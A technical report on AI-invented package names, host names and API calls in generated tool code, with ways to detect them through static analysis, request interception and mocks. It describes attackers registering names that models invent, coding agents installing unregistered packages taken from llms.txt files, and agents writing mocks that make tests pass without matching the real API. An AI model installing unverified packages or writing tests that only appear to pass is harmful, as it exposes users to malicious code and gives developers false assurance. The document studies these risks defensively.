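More recent figures are hard to compare because they depend on what is counted. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that eight models, some of them very small, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Also counting modules that come with Python, and therefore need no package, would have raised the figure to 32.3%.

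The wording of the request also affects how often models invent packages. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) separates induced inventions, where the user asks for a package that does not exist, from natural ones, where the model comes up with the name itself. The 87% rate that Dasu and colleagues found for made-up npm packages is for induced inventions, so it does not contradict the much lower rates here.

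Looking up a package name in the registry exposes an invented package only until an attacker registers that name. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, warn that the name then passes the check, and that the attacker can also mislead careful developers with convincing documentation and a project page. *Importing Phantoms* partly avoids this problem by also counting a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training data ended, since the model cannot have learned about it. This definition would catch an attacker's new package, but it would also count a legitimate new package as invented if the model happened to name it.

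The attack is practical. In an earlier experiment that Spracklen and colleagues cite, a researcher published a package under an invented name, and other people downloaded it and added it to their projects.

### Invented host names

The model can also invent the host name of the server that a tool calls. If nobody owns the domain, the request fails with a connection error. If somebody has registered it, they receive whatever the tool sends. For `create_calendar`, that would include the user's access token, and the domain's owner could send back a reply that looks normal. The placeholder `api.example.com`, which GPT-4.1 put into two specifications, doesn't carry this risk because example.com is permanently reserved, but another made-up address might.

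Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for invented host names in the output of two small commercial models from 2025. It gave them 685,339 prompts about 913 well-known brands and collected 2.1 million URLs, 37% of which did not work. About half of the failed URLs had an invented path on a real domain, and another 39.5% had an invented subdomain, the part in front of a company's own domain name. Outsiders normally cannot register either. The remaining 10.8% were on unregistered domains.

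Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains, but this does not fit its own breakdown. The 10.8% amounts to about 87,600 URLs, which cannot contain 250,000 different domains.

Outsiders registered some of the domains on Unit 42's list 18 to 51 days after its system flagged them, and one became the target of a ready-made phishing kit. The timing shows that models and attackers arrive at the same names, but the attackers may not have got them from a model, since criminals have long been able to guess plausible addresses for well-known brands.

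The rates are also weak evidence about tool code. Unit 42 designed its prompts to provoke inventions, and many of the prompts concerned websites for customers or employees. WAPIIBench tested API requests but did not report how many of the invented URLs had an invented host.

### Unclaimed names in documentation

Documentation can also contain package and host names that nobody has registered. In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup published a scan of llms.txt files, which coding agents can use to find a product's documentation. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) describes llms.txt as a proposed convention for giving language models and agents information about a website, usually a short summary and a list of important pages.

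The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that researchers scanned 6,214 domains of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, and found 8,265 llms.txt and llms-full.txt files. Of these, 120, each on a different site, pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

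The researchers then registered a handful of the names and published packages under them that did nothing except report back when a machine ran them. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. Records of which programs started the installations showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes from Nous Research.

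The agents took these names from the companies' own documentation rather than inventing them. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists human error, renamed or abandoned packages, copying mistakes and hallucinated documentation as possible reasons the names were free. A model used to write the documentation may therefore have invented some of them, but the scan does not show how many.

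The agent acts the same way whatever the origin. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said in an interview quoted by Schneier that agents and the people supervising them take a vendor's documentation as true. A model with such a file in its prompt can copy every name correctly and still install a stranger's code, and comparing the finished tool with the documentation would reveal no difference.

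## Checking tool code without running it

A static check reads the source code without running it, so it can find invented calls even in branches that nobody has tried. It compares each call with an index of what exists. This is fairly simple for library functions, but harder for web requests, where the name of the operation is inside a string.

### Checking a library call

Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, give an example of an invented function in pandas, a Python library for tables of data:

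```python
import pandas as pd
pd.read_exel("data.csv")
```

A static check of this code has four steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, a structure that shows which parts are imports, calls and arguments. Here the tree contains one call, to `read_exel` on `pd`, with a string as its only argument.
2. Resolve the name. The import line makes `pd` short for `pandas`, so the full name is `pandas.read_exel`.
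3. Look up the full name in an index of the installed version. The library has `read_excel` and `read_csv` but no `read_exel`, so the check reports an invented function.
4. If the name does exist, compare the arguments with the function's signature.

The fourth step works like this:

```
for each named argument in the call:
    if the signature has no such parameter, report an invented parameter
for each required parameter in the signature:
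    if the call does not supply it, report a missing argument
if the call has too many unnamed arguments, report them
for each argument whose type is known:
    if the parameter does not accept that type, report a wrong type
```

The call `datetime.timedelta(year=1)` fails the first of these tests. But the test can't detect invented arguments in calls to Python functions that accept any named argument.

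Khati and colleagues built a program that carries out the first three steps. It creates its index by importing each library, listing the public functions and recording the version. The index holds no signatures, so the program can't detect invented parameters, although the paper uses them as a main example of the problem. The program also has a few rules about meaning, such as one that reports `read_excel` when the file name ends in `.csv`.

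The test set was 200 short programs that GPT-5 wrote for five Python libraries. The checker found 141 of the 161 faulty programs (87.6%) and raised no false alarms on the 39 correct ones. It analysed all 200 in less than 0.2 seconds. These results are probably better than a developer could expect, because the researchers selected the kinds of errors the checker looks for, mostly misspelled functions and missing imports. With only 39 correct programs in the test, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

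The checker also repaired 124 of the faulty programs (77%), typically by substituting the most similar real name or adding an import. A repair can make matters worse by turning an invented call into a valid but wrong one. In one case, the checker changed `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task required `np.mean`.

Building an index by importing libraries has a risk, because importing a Python package runs its code. If an attacker has registered malware under a package name that a model invented, importing that package to index it would run the malware. The check should therefore import only packages the developer already trusts.

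Some libraries also create their functions only when the program runs. In Google's Python library, all resources are instances of a single class, and the library attaches their methods dynamically, according to the PyPI page *Type stubs for google-api-python-client*. A check that searches the library's source code will therefore not find the `insert` method for calendars. The stubs solve this by listing the methods and their types in a form type checkers can read. An independent developer publishes them, using a program that generates them from Google's Discovery files.

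A check of function names alone would miss calls with invalid or missing parameters. In *Mitigating API Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Mali (2026) built an index of 1,946 AWS operations from botocore, a Python library for AWS, and used it to check code for 7,784 tasks. Without help, the model's code passed in 84.8% of the tasks. Most of the failures came from invalid or missing parameters.

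### Checking a web request

For the `create_calendar` function in the first section, the four steps show only that `requests.post` exists and accepts a `json` argument. They would give the same result even if the path were made up. A useful check has to determine which request the code will send and compare it with the API's specification.

Wittern, Ying and colleagues (2017), in *Statically Checking Web API Requests in JavaScript*, developed such a check for code that uses jQuery, a JavaScript library. It predates code-writing language models, but the method does not depend on who wrote the code:

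1. Find the calls that send requests, such as `$.ajax`.
2. Trace backwards through the code to find everything that contributes to the URL, the method and the data. Replace any value that is unknown until the program runs with a placeholder, so that `"/tags/" + tag + "/media/recent"` becomes `/tags/{tag}/media/recent`.
3. Find a specification whose server address and base path match the beginning of the URL.
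4. Compare the rest of the path with the paths in that specification, one segment at a time.
5. Check that the specification allows the method for that path.
6. Check that the required query parameters are present and that the body has the right structure.

The second step is the difficult one because one function may build the URL and another send the request, so the check has to follow strings between functions. *Opportunities in Software Engineering Research for Web API Consumption* (2017) contrasts this with ordinary library calls in a statically typed language, which a program can read directly from the syntax tree.

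If the code can produce several URLs, for example because of an `if` statement, the checker keeps them all and reports an error only if none of the combinations fits. This reduces false alarms, but the checker can miss a faulty branch when another branch is correct.

The fourth step must handle path templates. In `/users/{id}`, `{id}` stands for any single segment, so `/users/42` matches and `/users/42/posts` does not. The path for creating an event in Google Calendar is also a template, with the calendar's identifier between `/calendars/` and `/events`.

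A check that matches paths against templates can also miss an invented endpoint. Suppose a model writes GET `/calendars/list` to list a user's calendars. Google has no such operation, but the path matches `/calendars/{calendarId}`, with "list" as the identifier. The request passes the check, and the server then looks for a calendar with that identifier.

OpenAPI also normally permits fields in the request body that the specification does not list, unless it explicitly forbids them. A check that strictly follows OpenAPI may therefore accept an invented optional field. To find invented names, the check has to report every unlisted field, even if OpenAPI allows it.

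### The calendar requests

The table shows the results of applying both kinds of check to the calendar requests from the first section. The middle column assumes the code sends the request directly, and the right-hand column shows the closest equivalent in Google's Python library. These results follow from the rules above and assume a complete specification, up-to-date stubs and a check that reports unlisted fields.

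| Variant | Web request against the specification | Library call against the index |
|---|---|---|
| Correct request | Passes | Passes |
| POST `/users/me/calendars` | Caught: no such path | `calendars().create(...)` caught: no such method |
| "name" instead of "summary" | Caught: unlisted field, and a required one is missing | Caught only if the index describes the fields of `body` |
| PUT `/calendars` | Caught: the path allows only POST | Cannot occur, because the library chooses the HTTP method |
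| "summary" missing | Caught if the file marks it as required | Caught only if the index records required fields |
| POST `/users/me/calendarList` with an "id" | Passes, although it is wrong | `calendarList().insert(...)` passes, although it is wrong |
| "userIp" added | Passes, perhaps with a warning | Passes as long as the index lists it |

The web check catches four of the six faulty requests, and misses the other two because they comply with the specification. For the library, detection depends largely on how detailed the index is, since `insert` takes the whole calendar as one argument called `body`. A check that uses only the signature of `insert` cannot determine whether the dictionary inside `body` contains "summary" or "name".

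### What type checkers find

Developers can run these checks with Mypy or Pyright, two widely used Python type checkers that resolve names and compare calls with signatures. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, April 2026) measured how many library hallucinations these tools find in code written by models.

Six models wrote the code: Claude 3, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three small open models. The tasks came from three sets of Python problems that require libraries. DS-1000 covers seven data science libraries, ODEX covers 79 libraries and BigCodeBench covers 139. The researchers ran the code and counted a failure as a hallucination if Python reported a missing module, a failed import, a missing attribute or a type error. This definition includes more than invented calls, because a type error can also come from passing the wrong kind of data to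 a real function.

Besides the two type checkers, they tested a grammar built automatically from the libraries' documentation. They also gave the code to OpenAI's o3-mini and asked whether it would run. The table shows the lowest and highest share of hallucinations that each method detected across the six models.

| Method | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
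| Mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar from documentation | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini as judge | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Even these figures overstate detection, because they count a program as detected if the tool reported anything. Miranda-Pena and colleagues examined about 200 hallucinations from each set of problems by hand. On DS-1000, Mypy or Pyright had flagged 57% of them, but only 38% for the right reason. On ODEX, the figures were 19% and 4%. A developer who follows a warning about an unrelated line may not find the real error.

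The researchers also judged whether any static method could plausibly have caught each hallucination in the sample. They estimated upper limits of 77% for DS-1000, 70.5% for ODEX and 48.5% for BigCodeBench. The limit may well be higher for names that were actually invented, because more than 30% of the apparent hallucinations in ODEX and BigCodeBench came from unclear task descriptions. For example, a model wrote code for a table and the test supplied a different kind of data, which no static check of the code could have revealed.

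Finding the largest group of errors that a better tool could catch requires following data through a program. In pandas, for example, averaging one column and averaging two can produce different kinds of object with different methods. If a type checker can't determine which kind the code produced, it can't check whether the next method called on that object exists.

Finding an error did not reliably lead to a repair. The researchers gave the type checkers' reports to o3-mini and asked it to fix the code. With Pyright's reports, it got about 23% of GPT-4's failing programs to run on DS-1000, 26% on ODEX and 4% on BigCodeBench. Without a type checker, it got 37%, 24% and 15% to run. Many of the repaired programs still gave the wrong answer. On DS-1000, using Pyright raised the share of all GPT-4's programs that were correct only from 47.7% to 48.7%.

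### Hallucination Inspector

*Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower task, in which a model replaces an outdated Android function with its successor. The prompt names the new function, so the model rarely has to guess it. But the new function may need an object that the old one did not, and the model has to write the code that creates it. The paper uses the term **scaffolding hallucination** for inventions in this surrounding code, such as nonexistent imports, constructors and constants.

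In their example, the old function for setting an audio stream takes a number, while the new one takes an `AudioAttributes` object that the program has to assemble with a helper called a builder. The model used the right new function, but it called `setStreamType` on the builder, which has no such method, and passed the constant `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which does not exist in the API.

Hallucination Inspector checks a model's code against a table of every public class, method and constant in Android, which it builds from documentation files that come with Android's development kit. The table also lists the methods each class inherits. The tool parses the code into a syntax tree and extracts the constants, method calls and chains of calls. It looks up each constant directly, but it can't do this for methods, because the same name can be valid on one object and invented on another.

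For a chain such as `f.g().h()`, it proceeds from left to right:

1. Find the type of `f` from its declaration.
2. Look for `g` among the methods of that type. If it is missing, report it and stop.
3. Take the type that `g` returns, and look for `h` among the methods of that type.
4. If a method returns nothing but another call follows it, report a broken chain.

The tool does not need a complete project, so it can check a fragment that a compiler would reject for other reasons. In a complete project, an ordinary Java compiler would catch both errors in the example.

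Tileria and colleagues tested it on 51 migrations by each of two open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Codestral 22B. They annotated the results themselves and found hallucinations in 26 of Qwen's and 21 of Codestral's. They also had GPT-5 mini judge the same code. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were correct, and recall is the share of hallucinated results that the method found.

| Method | Code written by | Precision | Recall |
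|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Inspector | Qwen2.5 | 100% | 73% |
| Hallucination Inspector | Codestral | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | Qwen2.5 | 67% | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini as judge | Codestral | 50% | 56% |

Most of the errors the tool missed involved arguments. It checks that a method exists but does not fully compare the argument types, so it accepts a call to a real method with parameters the method does not have. It also has trouble with callbacks, which are functions that the program supplies for Android to call later.

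The researchers also tried CodeBLEU, a standard score for how closely code resembles a correct solution, but it did not help detect hallucinations. For Qwen, the median score was 0.84 for results with hallucinations and 0.83 for those without, since one invented constant hardly changes the text.

### Language models as judges

GPT-5 mini wrongly reported 8 of Qwen's results and 10 of Codestral's, so half of its warnings about Codestral's code were false. The comparison favours Hallucination Inspector, though. GPT-5 mini's prompt contained the signatures of the old and new functions but not the rest of the documentation, so it had to rely on memory to tell whether a constant or builder method existed, while Hallucination Inspector could look everything up. GPT-5 mini's detections also counted only if it explained them correctly.

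In the study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, o3-mini had the same disadvantage. On DS-1000, it detected 78% of the hallucinations in code from Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, but only 26% of those in GPT-4's code. This is probably because stronger models invent more plausible names, which are harder for a judge working from memory to detect.

Both judges were small models, and neither study tested a frontier model of late 2026 that was given the documentation. Such a model would probably do much better, but a lookup is a faster way to check whether a name exists, and it gives the same answer every time. Even without documentation, o3-mini took about four seconds per program, compared with one second for Mypy and two and a half for Pyright.

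### Calls that a check cannot resolve

A checker can compare a request with a specification only if it can work out the URL. Wittern and colleagues set aside 3,178 requests from public JavaScript code because their program could not determine enough of the address, compared with 6,575 that it could match to an API. Some of the missing values were in other files, and others came from a configuration file or the user. The checker reports nothing about such requests, so a developer could assume they are correct. A better checker would list the requests it could not check.

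Tool code is probably easier in this respect, since a bare wrapper often has the path as plain text next to the call. But a server for a product that customers host themselves has to read the address from its settings, so the developer has to choose which specification the check uses.

If a function receives a `client` object and the code doesn't state its type, a check of its library calls can't determine where to find the object's methods. A check that resolves names poorly can miss errors even in direct calls. The grammar in the study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues missed an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`, because the code imported the class `CountVectorizer` by name and used it without the library's name in front.

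Type descriptions can also be too vague. NumPy's `random.choice` requires a one-dimensional list of options, but the type checkers accepted a call with a list of pairs because the description of that parameter does not specify the number of dimensions.

Static checks are particularly weak on replies from web services. In Python, `response.json()` returns data with no declared type, so a type checker accepts both `.get("events")` and `.get("items")`, regardless of which key the reply contains. A check could use the API's specification, which often describes the reply, but the check by Wittern and colleagues examines only what the code sends. It also ignores headers, so it would not detect a credential sent in the wrong header.

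The index may also be out of date. Since version 2.0, Google's Python library has included its own copies of the Discovery files instead of downloading them when the program starts, and Google releases a new version every week. The developer of the stubs warns that they can be updated infrequently. The service, the installed library and the stubs may therefore correspond to three different versions of the same API. Checking code against an old index can miss calls to operations that the service has since removed, and can flag new operations as invented.

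### False alarms

Wittern and colleagues' results show how much a check depends on its specifications. The checker flagged 1,477 of the 6,575 requests as not matching any endpoint, and the researchers examined all of them by hand.

| Cause of the warning | Requests |
|---|---|
| Error in the specification, mostly an outdated base path | 867 |
| Endpoint missing from the specification | 210 |
| Checker failed to recognise a valid request | 261 |
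| Method differs from the specification | 112 |
| Deprecated API | 16 |
| Misspelling, misread documentation or unusual port number | 11 |

The paper reports a precision of 96%, but this figure includes approved requests as well as warnings, and warnings caused by a faulty specification count as correct. Only 139 of the 1,477 warnings, about 9%, concerned a possible error in the code, which is the more relevant figure for a developer. In 74 of those cases, the code used GET where the specification required POST, and the server accepted the request anyway.

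A larger share of the warnings would be real for code that a model writes from memory, because more of that code is wrong. The checker wrongly flagged about 21% of valid requests. If 9% of a model's requests had an invented URL, as with GPT-4o in WAPIIBench, and the checker caught all of them, about one warning in three would be real. With correct specifications, the checker would have flagged only about 4% of valid requests, and roughly seven warnings in ten would be real. Updating the specification can therefore improve such a check more than refining the analysis. The collection's maintainers had already corrected the faulty files when the researchers reported the errors.

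Warnings about query parameters were more reliable than warnings about request bodies. Of the 41 warnings about query parameters, 24 revealed a real mistake, in which the code sent a required value in the body instead of the URL. But 17 of the 18 warnings about request bodies were false, mostly because the code had already converted the data to text and the checker required an object.

The grammar rejected the valid value `tf.int32` because the documentation used to build the grammar did not show that `int32` belongs to the library TensorFlow, which the code abbreviates as `tf`. Type checkers also raise many false alarms. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran Pyright on GPT-3.5's code for BigCodeBench, only 28% of the programs it flagged contained an error.

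### Legal but wrong calls

As *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* points out, static analysis can't show whether a call solves the task. Better indexes and better analysis therefore would not catch a request that the API allows but that is wrong for the task, such as the one that adds an existing calendar to a user's list.

In one experiment in their July 2026 follow-up, Maninger and colleagues blocked every token that would have broken the specification, so none of the requests contained an invented endpoint or parameter. On average, the open models still solved only 28% of the original tasks in full completion and 57% when given the endpoint. Some of the failed programs did not run, but about 53% of the attempts in full completion, and 28% with the endpoint supplied, ran and contained nothing invented, yet did not do what the task asked.

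These shares are probably higher than they would be in code that a model writes freely and a developer checks afterwards, because a model that is prevented from writing an invented name has to use a real one, which may not fit. A check for invented names would still have approved all of these requests. Finding the mistakes requires comparing each request with the task, which a person or a model acting as judge could do. The two studies of judges did not measure this, since one covered only whether the code would run and the other covered invented names.

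## Testing against a stand-in for the API

Comparing a request with the task requires knowing exactly what the tool sends, and the simplest way to find out is to run the tool. A test can direct the request to a stand-in, usually called a mock, which answers in place of the service. If the request went to the real service, every test of `create_calendar` would leave a new calendar in someone's account. *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* (2025) warns that testing against live systems can also corrupt data and produce results that vary from run to run.

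A stand-in must contain correct information about the real API to reject an invented call. That information comes from the API provider in some stand-ins and from whoever wrote the test in others.

### Intercepting the request

WAPIIBench runs code that could send any request to any server, so it has to stop the requests before they leave the machine. It also has to copy each request, because the code sends the request but does not return it.

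Their method makes use of the way Axios works. Axios turns every call into a configuration object, which holds the method, the URL, the headers, the query parameters and the body. It then passes this object to an adapter, the component that does the sending. The benchmark uses *axios-mock-adapter*, a library that replaces this component with one that sends nothing. According to *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation*, the process goes roughly like this:

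1. Cut off whatever the model wrote after the API call, since models often continue with unnecessary or broken code.
2. Run the rest with the replacement adapter in place.
3. Save the configuration object that Axios passes to the adapter.
4. Compare it with the expected request, one part at a time.
5. Validate it against the API's specification.

A developer can do the first half of this in a few lines. Here `createCalendar` is a JavaScript version of the tool from the first section:

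```javascript
const mock = new MockAdapter(axios);
mock.onAny().reply(200, {});            // answer everything, send nothing

await createCalendar("Example Calendar", "America/Los_Angeles");

const request = mock.history.post[0];   // the first POST request
```

WAPIIBench stores the expected request as a similar object. For this task, the object holds the POST method, the full URL ending in `/calendar/v3/calendars`, and a body with the calendar's title and time zone.

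The recorded request also contains headers that Axios adds by itself, such as `Content-Type`, so the comparison has to allow for them. Python has similar libraries, such as `responses`, which intercepts HTTP calls made with the `requests` library.

Interception avoids the hardest part of a static check, which is working out what the code would send. By the time the request is intercepted, the program has already joined the pieces of the URL and converted the body to text. But a test covers only the branches it runs, whereas a static check also covers the others.

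What a test can check also depends on where it intercepts the request. axios' *Testing*, a guide for developers who use the library, describes two options. A test can replace all of Axios, but then it can check only what the tool passed to functions such as `axios.get`. Or it can replace just the adapter, so that code that modifies outgoing requests still runs. In one of the guide's examples, such code adds an access token to every request, and the test checks the `Authorization` header. A test like this would catch a credential in the wrong header, an error that the static check by Wittern and colleagues ignores.

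### Why the benchmark makes two comparisons

The table shows both comparisons for variants of the calendar request. Paths are relative to `/calendar/v3`, and the last column follows from the two before it.

| Request | Compared with the expected request | Compared with the specification | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| POST `/calendars` with summary, timeZone | Same | Legal | Correct |
| POST `/users/me/calendars` with summary, timeZone | Different URL | No such path | Invented endpoint |
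| POST `/calendars` with name, timeZone | Different field | No such field | Invented parameter |
| POST `/users/me/calendarList` with an id | Different URL and fields | Legal | Legal but wrong |
| POST `/calendars` with summary, timeZone, prettyPrint | One extra parameter | Legal | Harmless, but not a match |

A check against the specification alone would pass the request that adds an existing calendar to the user's list. A comparison with the expected request alone would fail it, but would not show whether the endpoint exists. The developer needs to know whether it does, because a model that invents a path probably lacks documentation, while a model that picks the wrong real path may have misunderstood the task.

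The last row shows that comparing a call with one expected request can be too strict. Google's `prettyPrint` parameter only adds line breaks and indentation to the reply, but WAPIIBench would count a call that includes it as incorrect. The benchmark's prompt discourages such extras, but ordinary tasks are less precisely specified, so code that makes a legal but unexpected request is worth checking but may still be correct.

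If a request matches the expected one but still violates the specification, either the expected request or the specification is wrong.

The specification can also be too lenient. The shortened Google Calendar file in the paper's appendix marks no field of the request body as required, although "summary" is required in Google's documentation. A request with only a time zone would be valid under that file, and only the comparison with the expected request would show that "summary" was missing.

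### Stand-ins that answer

Recording the request shows nothing about how the tool handles the reply. For that, the stand-in has to return something realistic. It can also produce situations that would be hard to arrange with the real service, as in an example from Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*. A payment function may ask the bank for authorisation up to three times, but only if the previous attempt timed out. In the test, a mock of the bank times out once and then approves the payment:

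```java
when(bank.authorize(anyString(), anyDouble()))
    .thenThrow(new TimeoutException())
    .thenReturn(true);
...
verify(bank, times(2)).authorize("card-001", 150.0);
```

A correct function stops after the approval. A faulty one makes a third call but also reports success, so checking its result would not reveal the mistake. The last line catches it by requiring exactly two calls.

The mock works well here because the fault is in the function's own logic. Whether it can also be used to check that the bank's API has an operation called `authorize` depends on where its information about the API comes from. There are four common sources.

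Whoever writes a mock, whether a person or a model, lists the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. In *axios-mock-adapter*, `mock.onGet("/users").reply(200, ...)` accepts a GET request to `/users`, whether or not any real service has that path. The library answers all other requests with a 404 by default. A developer can instead have it raise an exception that describes the unexpected request, which makes the failure easier to diagnose, or forward such requests to the network, which defeats the purpose of the test.

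Programs such as Prism read an API's OpenAPI specification and start a local server that behaves as the specification describes. The tool sends its requests to this server instead of the real one. An invented path or a wrong method produces an error. The server bases its replies on the specification's examples or reply formats, so it can also expose an invented field in the reply. If the tool looks for "events" and the reply has "items", the tool finds nothing, and a test that expects an event fails.

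An invented field in the request may still go undetected, as it can in a static check. With the shortened calendar file, a server that strictly follows OpenAPI would accept "name" in place of "summary". The developer can prevent this by adding `additionalProperties: false` to the relevant parts of a copy of the file. This kind of server also usually stores no data, so a calendar the tool creates does not appear when the tool later requests a list of calendars.

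Tools such as VCR.py for Python send real requests on the first run and save them with their replies in a file called a cassette. Later runs replay the saved replies. These replies come from the service itself, so they include details that the documentation leaves out. But the first run requires an account and credentials.

A replay tool also has to match each request to a saved reply. By default, VCR.py compares the method and URL but not the body. If a model later changes "summary" to "name" in `create_calendar`, the method and URL stay the same, so the test gets the old successful reply and still passes. Adding the body to the comparison fixes this.

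Tests must also use values that occur in the stand-in's data. *Independent Test Generation for RESTful APIs* notes that a model can easily write a valid identifier but is very unlikely to guess one that is in a mock database. Its system, TECTON, searches the codebase for mock data and adds it to the model's prompt, which raised test coverage by up to 20%. A model that writes tests against a recording would need to see the recording for the same reason.

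In a contract test, for example with Pact, the tool's developer writes down each request and the reply the tool needs. The tool's tests run against a mock with these expectations and save them in a contract file. The provider then sends the same requests to its real service and checks the replies. The developer's tests can't catch an invented endpoint, because the mock accepts any request the developer wrote down, but the provider's check will fail. Contract testing works well between teams in one company, but it is rarely possible for a tool that wraps a public API, since Google, for example, is unlikely to run contracts for every developer who uses its calendar API.

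The table shows how each stand-in would typically respond to two of the invented calls.

| Stand-in | POST `/users/me/calendars` | "name" instead of "summary" |
|---|---|---|
| Mock by the test's author | Accepted if the author believes it exists | Accepted, unless the mock checks the body |
| Server based on the specification | Rejected | Depends on how strict the file is |
| Recording of a correct request | Rejected, because nothing matches | Accepted, unless the replay compares the body |
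| Contract test | Rejected once the provider runs it | Rejected once the provider runs it, if the service requires "summary" |

### A test that contains the same mistake

Suppose a model writes the calendar tool from memory and invents the path. Credentials are left out here to keep the code short.

```javascript
async function createCalendar(title, timeZone) {
  const response = await axios.post(
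    CALENDAR_API + "/users/me/calendars",          // no such path
    { summary: title, timeZone: timeZone });
  return response.data;
}
```

The developer asks for a test, and the same model writes one:

```javascript
test("creates a calendar", async () => {
  const mock = new MockAdapter(axios);
  mock.onPost(CALENDAR_API + "/users/me/calendars")
      .reply(200, { id: "abc123", summary: "Team" });

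  const calendar = await createCalendar("Team", "Europe/Zurich");

  expect(calendar.id).toBe("abc123");
});
```

The test passes, and a coverage report would show 100% because the test runs every line of the tool. But every call to the real service would fail with a 404. The test shows only that the tool sends its request to the path in the mock, and the model wrote the path in both the tool and the mock from the same wrong idea of the API.

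Changing one line is enough to expose the mistake:

```javascript
  mock.onPost(CALENDAR_API + "/calendars")         // from Google's documentation
```

Now no entry in the mock matches the tool's request, so the library returns a 404, Axios throws an error and the test fails. To catch invented fields as well, the developer can pass the expected body to `onPost` as the second argument.

An example in axios' *Testing* has the same structure as the model's test. The function requests `/api/users/1`, and the test checks that it called `axios.get` with `/api/users/1`. This can catch an accidental change to the path later, but it can't show that the original path was correct.

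The problem is worse with SDKs in Python, where the test may not even need to mention the invented name:

```python
service = MagicMock()
service.calendars().create(body=calendar).execute()   # no error
```

A `MagicMock` accepts almost any function name and any arguments, so the invented `create` works as well as the real `insert`. Python's `create_autospec` builds a mock from a real object, and that mock rejects functions the object lacks. For Google's library, the object has to be the one that `service.calendars()` returns. A mock built from `service` alone would include `calendars` but not the functions of the object it returns, so it would still accept `service.calendars().create()`.

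A mock reply written by the model can contain the same mistake as the tool code. If the tool looks for calendar events under "events" but the real API uses a different field name, the model will probably use "events" in the mock reply too. The test then passes, although the tool would report an empty calendar to every user.

### Mocks in tests by coding agents

These tests are a concern because models often write mocks. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1.25 million commits, or saved sets of changes, from 2025. They came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript or TypeScript projects that contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. The study attributed a commit to an agent if the author or co-author field named a coding agent.

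| | Coding agents | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 48,563 | 1,206,315 |
| Share of commits that changed tests | 23% | 13% |
| Share of test commits that added mocks | 36% | 26% |

The counts show that the last row is a share of the commits that changed tests, although the abstract describes it as a share of all commits by agents.

The difference was smaller within individual projects. In the 179 projects with at least 50 agent commits and 10 test commits, the median share of test commits with new mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In 282 projects that used agents less, the medians were 27% and 24%, which the researchers call a negligible difference. Part of the overall gap may come from the kinds of projects that use agents heavily. The commits counted as non-agent also probably include some code that a model wrote without leaving a trace in the commit.

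n8n-mcp, an MCP server, is one of the ten projects with the most agent-written mocks. Agents made 221 commits to its tests, and 67 of these added mocks.

Hora and Robbes identified mocks by looking for words such as "mock", "stub" and "fake" in the names used in test code. A manual check of 100 commits confirmed 94 of them. This method doesn't show whether a mock replaces a web service, a database or another part of the same program. The researchers also did not check whether the mocks matched what they replaced. They point out that a passing test with mocks is reassuring only if the mocks do match, which becomes harder to ensure as the real code changes.

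Developers can give agents instructions about mocking, but most do not. In October 2025, GitHub had about 112,000 CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for Claude Code. Of these, 102,000 mentioned tests and only 13,000 mentioned mocks. Home Assistant, a home automation project, told agents to mock external APIs with "realistic JSON data", and 61 of the 87 test commits agents made to the project added mocks. An instruction to use recorded API replies would be safer, because a model can write realistic replies that contain invented fields.

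Ning and colleagues checked how well mocks match the components they imitate. Their benchmark, MockBench, has 165 tasks from Java and Python projects. Each task is a set of tests with all the mock-related code removed, and a model has to write the missing code. They tested six models, and three coding agents that all used DeepSeek-v4-pro. The agents had no network connection and couldn't see the code of the components they had to imitate, so their task resembled writing a mock for a web service from memory.

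The table shows results for the 106 Python tasks. The last column shows how closely the mocks' programmed answers matched those in the reference tests, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Model or agent | Test cases that passed | Score for programmed answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 72 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro alone | 87% | 64 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 96% | 49 |
| OpenCode | 83% | 50 |
| Claude Code | 79% | 49 |

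DeepSeek passed more tests with mini-SWE-agent than alone, but its mocks were less faithful to the reference. The agents could run the tests and revise their code until it worked, and a passing test does not require a faithful mock. Giving the agents more time produced more passing tests but not more faithful mocks. On the Java tasks, however, the agents' programmed answers scored higher than those of the six models, averaging 69 compared with 62.

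Return values were the hardest part. On the Python tasks, the models averaged 86 for choosing the right function to imitate and 68 for getting its return value right. If this also holds for web services, invented fields in mock replies may be more common than invented endpoints, and they are harder to notice.

These scores overstate the problem somewhat, because a mock can differ from the reference and still be reasonable. MockBench also starts from code that works, so it does not measure how often a mock hides an invented call. No study seems to have measured that directly. It would be easy to do with WAPIIBench's 395 tasks, by having a model write both the tool and its tests without documentation and then counting how many illegal calls pass the tests.

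### Keeping the stand-in independent

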